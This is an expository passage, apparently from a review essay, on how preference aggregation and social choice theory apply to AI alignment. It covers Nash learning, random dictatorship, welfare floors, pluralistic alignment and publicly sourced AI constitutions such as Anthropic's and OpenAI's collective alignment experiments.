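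But Nash learning's guarantee is about the worst case, and standard training sometimes does better. Suppose each of the 100 annotators values their first choice at 1, their second at 0.5 and their last at 0. Then b has an average utility of 0.725 and a has 0.55, so standard training, which picks b, does better. If the 55 annotators who rank a first instead value both other responses at 0, the average for b falls to 0.45 and Nash learning, which picks a, does better. The rankings are the same in both cases, so a developer who has only comparisons cannot tell which rule picks the better response.

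Losses on real preferences may be much smaller than the bounds. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) took people's ratings of four coffees, simulated one comparison per person, and tested each method on held-out ratings. Nash learning had an average distortion of 1.28 in the worst-served group. Their method reduced this to 1.08. It varies the lottery with the groups a person belongs to and extends the Nash guarantee to every group.

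A second comparison from each annotator would give more information about how much people care. In the case where 20% of annotators love response a, suppose each annotator compares a with two other responses, and their first answer doesn't influence their second. About 31% of them would choose a both times, compared with 25% for any other response. A rule could use this difference to identify a. Neither standard training nor Nash learning does, because both pool the comparisons without recording who made them, so the η/2 limit still applies to both methods.

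Halpern and colleagues describe results for annotators whose utilities depend linearly on known features. Under mild conditions, two comparisons from each annotator are enough to work out the whole mix of preferences in the population. A developer could then maximise the sum of utilities, their product, or any other function of them. The time people take to answer may also show how strongly they feel.

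### Answering as a random annotator would

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proves that standard training gives each person the same average utility as drawing an annotator at random for each query and making the choice that annotator would make. This seems to contradict the Borda result. The proof assumes that everyone's utility is a weighted sum of the same features, and that users send the same mix of queries that annotators saw.

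The Borda result concerns the order of the rewards, whereas Wojtowicz and colleagues study a later stage, the finished model. They assume it chooses between two responses with the probabilities that the Bradley–Terry formula assigns. In the example with 100 annotators, such a model picks a over b 37% of the time, while a random annotator would do so 55% of the time. It picks a over c more often than a random annotator would. Over all three pairs, the model picks each response exactly as often as random annotators would, so each person gets the same average utility from the model's choices as from the annotators', whatever they think each response is worth. This is no longer true if the developer pushes training so hard that the model always gives the highest-scoring response, because then everyone gets b.

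Economists call it a random dictatorship when one person, drawn by lot, decides for everyone. The rule is strategyproof, because a person's report matters only if the draw picks them, and then they get exactly what they asked for. (The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't rule this out, since it covers only rules that leave nothing to chance.)

A random dictatorship can produce far less utility than the best available response. Suppose 100 people each have a favourite response that is worth 1 to them and 0 to everyone else, and a compromise is worth 0.9 to all of them. A random dictatorship never picks the compromise, so the average utility is 0.01 instead of 0.9. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the loss can be arbitrarily close to 100%, for instance when a few people care intensely about something and a large majority mildly prefers the opposite.

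Standard training is strategyproof only under conditions that annotators and developers rarely meet. Nobody gains by misreporting their preferences if annotators always choose the response they prefer and the model samples responses according to the Bradley–Terry probabilities. But real annotators waver between responses they value almost equally, and an annotator who always picks the same one in such cases gains influence over the model. If the model always gives the highest-scoring response, people can also gain by misreporting, as under any Borda count.

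### Limits on harm

Wojtowicz and colleagues also tested several rules on real preferences. They used 2,387 annotators' choices between language-model responses to estimate how much each person cared about 15 features of the text. They then calculated how each person would fare under three rules: maximising total utility, standard training, and a random dictatorship built into a single model. Each rule left some people worse off than if the model had chosen between responses at random.

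A welfare floor prevents this. The developer maximises total utility while keeping everyone's utility at or above a set level. This effectively gives extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below the floor. When the researchers added floors, nobody fell below them, but average utility dropped, and it dropped further as they raised the floors. The loss came from protecting a small number of people who needed it. A developer can choose any floor that some model can meet, and the highest such floor satisfies the worst-off rule.

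The random dictatorship did better than its worst case suggests, losing only a limited share of the achievable utility here and in three other sets of choices, about kidney allocation, food donations and trolley problems. In the kidney and food data, people mostly wanted the same things but differed in how strongly.

All these results depend on the assumption that utility is a weighted sum of fixed features. A feature can be any property of a response, including a combination of simpler ones, so this is less restrictive than it sounds. But if a person cares about something that the features leave out, the calculation may put them above the floor when they are below it. Wojtowicz and colleagues don't claim that 15 features are enough. Their guarantees are exact only if the developer freezes the language model's internal representation of text and trains just a final layer on top of it, and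 approximate if training also changes the representation. The developer also needs to know roughly what users will ask.

The method also has to compare different people's utilities, which it does by measuring how consistently each person chooses. It therefore can't distinguish careless annotators from those with weak preferences, and it gives both less weight in the total. Standard training has a similar bias and also gives more influence to people who contribute more comparisons. When developers recruit annotators, they are therefore deciding how much different people's preferences count.

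## Should all users get the same behaviour, and who should decide it?

The choice of annotators matters so much because every user gets the same model. If a model behaved differently for different people, fewer disagreements would need a common answer. This is the idea behind pluralistic alignment, which means designing AI to reflect several legitimate points of view instead of one averaged view.

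*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes three kinds of pluralistic model. Suppose a user asks whether it is wrong to eat meat. An Overton pluralistic model gives every reasonable answer. Its name comes from the Overton window, the political term for the range of acceptable opinions. A steerable model answers from a viewpoint the user chooses, such as utilitarianism or Buddhism. A distributionally pluralistic model matches the spread of opinion in a population, so if 30% of people think eating meat is wrong, it gives that answer 30% of the time. This is useful for simulating a survey but an odd way to advise one person.

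In each case, somebody still has to decide standing, or whose views count. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if suggestive evidence supports it or large parts of the population agree with it, and they allow developers to add restrictions for safety. If the range of reasonable answers is too wide, the model will present weak views as equal to strong ones. A steerable model needs a list of permitted viewpoints, which might leave out hateful ones. A distributional model needs a reference population, and it will repeat harmful opinions as often as that population holds them.

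The three forms also need different tests, as *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out. For example, a model may change its answers when a user asks it to speak for a religious group but still misrepresent the group's beliefs.

### Several reward models instead of one

Sorensen and colleagues found signs that standard training makes a model's answers less representative of the spread of human opinion. One remedy is to train several reward models. In the earlier example with 100 annotators, a single reward model mispredicted every comparison, but two reward models, one for each ranking, reproduce every comparison exactly when weighted 55% and 45%.

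Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, find such sets of reward models without knowing who the annotators are. They train one model on the share of annotators who preferred each response, train the next on the errors that remain, and adjust the weights each time. On four datasets, sets of two to four models matched the annotators' split better than any single model that always backs one response. The gains tapered off around six models. A single model that outputs probabilities would be harder to beat.

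The method cannot identify which groups exist. Suppose half the annotators rank three responses a, b, c and the other half rank them c, b, a. Every pair splits 50–50. The pairs would split the same way if half the annotators ranked the responses b, a, c and the other half c, a, b. Yet b is the favourite of half the annotators in the second population and of none in the first.

A developer can use the set of models in any of Sorensen's three ways: show users an answer from each model, pick the model that suits the user, or draw one at random according to the weights. The random draw comes close to a random dictatorship, so it can miss a compromise that everyone likes. Halpern and colleagues keep the set small partly to avoid extreme personalisation, which could trap people in echo chambers. They also prove that a developer can drop the models that disagree most with the population without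 losing much accuracy, though somebody must decide how much disagreement is too much.

### Conflicts that personalisation leaves

Personalisation works well when only the user bears the consequences. If one person wants blunt answers and another wants gentle ones, both can have what they want. But the three researchers who share a computer would gain little from three personal assistants, because they would still have to share the computer.

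Other conflicts involve people who are not users. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) imagine asking users whether they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted stories. Most say yes, and a personalised model could satisfy each of them at the expense of the copyright holders. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might have a veto. Safety limits raise a similar problem, since a ban on helping people build weapons is useless if each user can switch it off. Developers also have to choose default behaviour for people who never change the settings.

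Personalised models can still help with a shared decision by voting. In *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, Freedman (2026) gives annotators their own reward models, which vote as a jury on which response the AI should give. As people's values change, the developer can update the jury without collecting a large new dataset. In tests with simulated annotators from different historical periods, both the make-up of the jury and the voting rule could change the outcome substantially.

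### A constitution from the public

Some developers have asked the public about the rules that everyone must share. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth et al., 2024) reports an experiment by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project. The two organisations recruited 1,002 American adults, a sample representative by age, gender, income and geography, but not balanced by race because the survey company's tools did not allow it. They excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI, since a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. Only 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT in March 2023, so the filter may have removed a large part of the public.

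Participants used Polis, an online platform where people submit short statements and vote on each other's. The organisers supplied the first 21 statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's own constitution. Participants added more than a thousand and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything they considered irrelevant, which left 275 statements. They rejected "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model couldn't do so. An AI agent that can send emails could follow that rule, so organisers today would have less reason to exclude it.

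An algorithm then sorted participants into two opinion groups by their votes. Each statement's score was the estimated share of one group that agreed with it, multiplied by the estimated share of the other. Like Nash's product, this score falls sharply if one side does badly. Suppose the larger group contains 80% of participants. A statement with 95% support in that group and 60% in the smaller one has 88% support overall but scores only 0.57, while a statement with 86% support in both groups scores 0.74. The method therefore protects the smaller group from the larger one, but not a minority spread across both, as people with disabilities might be.

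The organisers took statements in order of score, starting with the highest, until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution. They thought training was more likely to work if the two documents were similar in length. This put the cut-off at 0.723, just above the median score of 0.70, so a different target could have changed the contents considerably. Three people then merged similar statements by hand and reworded them as instructions. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

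Constitutional training uses an AI model in place of annotators for part of the feedback. The model picks whichever of two responses better fits a principle, and these choices train the reward model. The principles thus have much the same role as annotators, and when they conflict, the reward model pools the choices made under each. Huang and colleagues gave every principle equal weight and did not ask participants how to trade them off. They acknowledge that real use would need much more human input on this point.

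### Did public input change the model?

Huang and colleagues trained a second model on Anthropic's constitution and kept everything else the same. The two constitutions shared about half their concepts. The public constitution put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and it more often described what the AI should do than what it should avoid.

The public's model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a standard test, which checks whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question doesn't give enough information. The two models scored almost the same on general knowledge (72.3% against 72.4%) and school mathematics (85.6% against 85.2%). Human raters found them about equally helpful but slightly preferred the model based on Anthropic's constitution for harmlessness. The public's model would lose about 53% of those comparisons, a gap of 22 points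 on a chess-style rating scale that was only just statistically significant. One possible reason for the gap is that the word "harmless" appears six times in Anthropic's constitution, whereas the organisers had removed repetition from the public's.

On political questions, the public's model was 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of American opinion, across the spectrum from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this happened because it more often declined to give political opinions. If so, input from a representative sample of the public made the model's answers less representative of public opinion. People can want an AI to be impartial without wanting it to share their views, so a developer cannot measure how well a model follows the public's wishes by checking how closely its answers match opinion polls. The experiment did not directly test whether the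 model followed its constitution.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) started from specific responses instead of general principles. The company recruited about 1,000 people who could read English from 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. Each person ranked four responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained the rankings. OpenAI chose prompts on subjects where people might reasonably disagree. GPT-5 Thinking then ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave.

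People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% is hard to interpret because OpenAI had previously trained the ranking model on human preference data, so some of the agreement may come from that training rather than from a match between the Model Spec and people's views.

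OpenAI used two methods to turn the disagreements into proposed changes. In one, a model generated amendments and tested whether they brought its rankings closer to people's. In the other, a researcher drafted amendments after reading people's explanations. The researcher noticed things the model missed, such as how people wanted the AI to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent, but this method would be hard to use with many more participants. Internal reviewers then adopted some proposals, postponed others and declined the rest. They considered whether a model could reliably infer a user's intent, as well as risks that a person judging a single response might overlook, such as whether a looser rule could enable mass political persuasion.

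These are sensible reasons to depart from a survey, but they leave the final decision to the company. OpenAI did not ask participants whether the proposals reflected their views, and it focused on widely shared preferences. Anthropic's experiment followed the public's votes more closely, but it produced a research model.

### Reasons as well as votes

A person's choice between two responses doesn't reveal the reason for it. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who writes "I have a flurk in my glooben!" One response asks for the message in English, and a longer one asks what the two words mean. An annotator preferred the longer one and wrote that the shorter one seemed dismissive. A developer who saw only the choice might conclude that people like detail.

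Bell and colleagues used language models to turn annotators' written reasons into general principles, group similar ones and summarise each group. They did the same with people's statements about how AI should behave, and combined five principles from each source into a constitution. They showed 51 people this constitution and one that an earlier method had inferred from annotators' choices alone. Forty-one preferred the new constitution for themselves, and 40 preferred it for governing AI in the United States. Many of them mentioned accuracy, safety, ethics or fairness.

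The comparison doesn't show that the annotators' reasons were responsible, because the new constitution also drew on the statements of values, which mention safety and fairness far more often than the reasons do.

Another 50 people rated individual principles from the two constitutions and showed no clear preference for either set. Bell and colleagues conclude that a constitution's appeal depends on how its principles work together. If they are right, voting on one statement at a time, as on Polis, may not produce the constitution people would like best. But both sets averaged about 4.5 out of 5 for personal use, which left little room for a difference to appear. Bell and colleagues regard their constitution as only a candidate, which the people it affects should discuss and ratify.

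### Would formal guarantees help?

In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) object that the collective constitution process "provides no formal guarantees" and ignores established results from social choice theory. They propose treating the choice of principles as a multi-winner election, which selects a set of options instead of one. Theorists have designed rules for such elections that guarantee each group influence in proportion to its size.

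Suppose 100 people are choosing ten principles for a constitution. Sixty of them support one list of ten, and the other 40 support a list that shares no principles with the first. Choosing the most popular principles gives all ten places to the majority. If the two camps formed the two opinion groups, the score that Huang and colleagues used would be close to zero for every principle. A proportional rule would take six principles from the first list and four from the second.

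This is a good way to choose a parliament, but a constitution's principles all apply to the same responses. If the majority wants the AI to refuse medical questions and the minority wants it to answer them, including both principles doesn't settle what it should do. Requiring support from both groups therefore makes more sense for rules that bind everyone. But the constitution then omits whatever the groups disagree about, so the developer or the model has to decide those questions.

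A guarantee about the vote would also not cover the organisers' other choices, including whom to recruit, which statements to remove and how to train the model. Bachmann and colleagues partly answer this by proposing collective decisions throughout development, beginning with whether to build a system at all. They also suggest tests for the finished system, such as checking that stating your preferences never gets you a worse result. A developer could run an AI with and without one person's input and count how often that person prefers the result without it. Nobody can expect a language model to pass every time, but people could compare systems by their failure rates.

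### Norms instead of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI should follow norms suited to its role, negotiated by the people affected, rather than aim to combine preferences. For example, a self-driving car should obey the rules of the road, and an assistant should help its user without harming others. They point out that annotators already judge whether a response is helpful or harmless, which is different from saying what they personally want. They treat preferences as evidence about what people value, not as the thing an AI should maximise.

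Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue on practical grounds that no company or government has an incentive to build an AI that serves all of humanity impartially, but many could benefit from common limits. People should also find it easier to agree on a few rules than on a ranking of every possible outcome. If they can't agree, they can run separate systems wherever the effects on others are small. Where the effects are large, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hope the parties will at least negotiate minimal safety standards.

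Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, reach a similar position from the idea that AI systems need a justification that the people they affect could accept. They argue that telling an AI to be helpful, honest and harmless doesn't provide that justification, and gives too little guidance when several parties have claims on the AI. They favour principles that come from a fair process. Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, are less hopeful about current methods, arguing that crowdsourcing, human feedback and constitutional training all fail to make an AI's answers legitimate when reasonable people disagree about morality.

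Norms do not remove the need to aggregate. Suppose the three researchers want a norm for their scheduling agent. "Use the computer where it is worth most" selects plan X, which has the highest total utility, while "give everyone an equal share" selects plan Z. A will argue for the first norm and C for the second, so their disagreement about plans becomes a disagreement about norms. If they negotiate, whoever has the best alternative can hold out for more, as C could after finding a machine to rent. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want negotiations to start from a fair position, but someone has to decide what that is. They also suggest that an AI could follow norms that people would agree on, but predicting that agreement requires a theory of how people's competing claims combine. They call for work that draws on bargaining theory and social choice.

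Moving the problem may still make it easier. The researchers could settle on a norm before they know whose simulation will be urgent, then use it for hundreds of decisions without reporting their utilities each time. People may also agree more about norms than about outcomes. In Anthropic's experiment, the median gap between the shares of people who agreed and disagreed with a statement was 75 percentage points. But as Huang and colleagues acknowledge, people who agree on a general principle may disagree about how to apply it. Nearly everyone, including A and C, can support a "fair" AI while disagreeing about what fairness requires.
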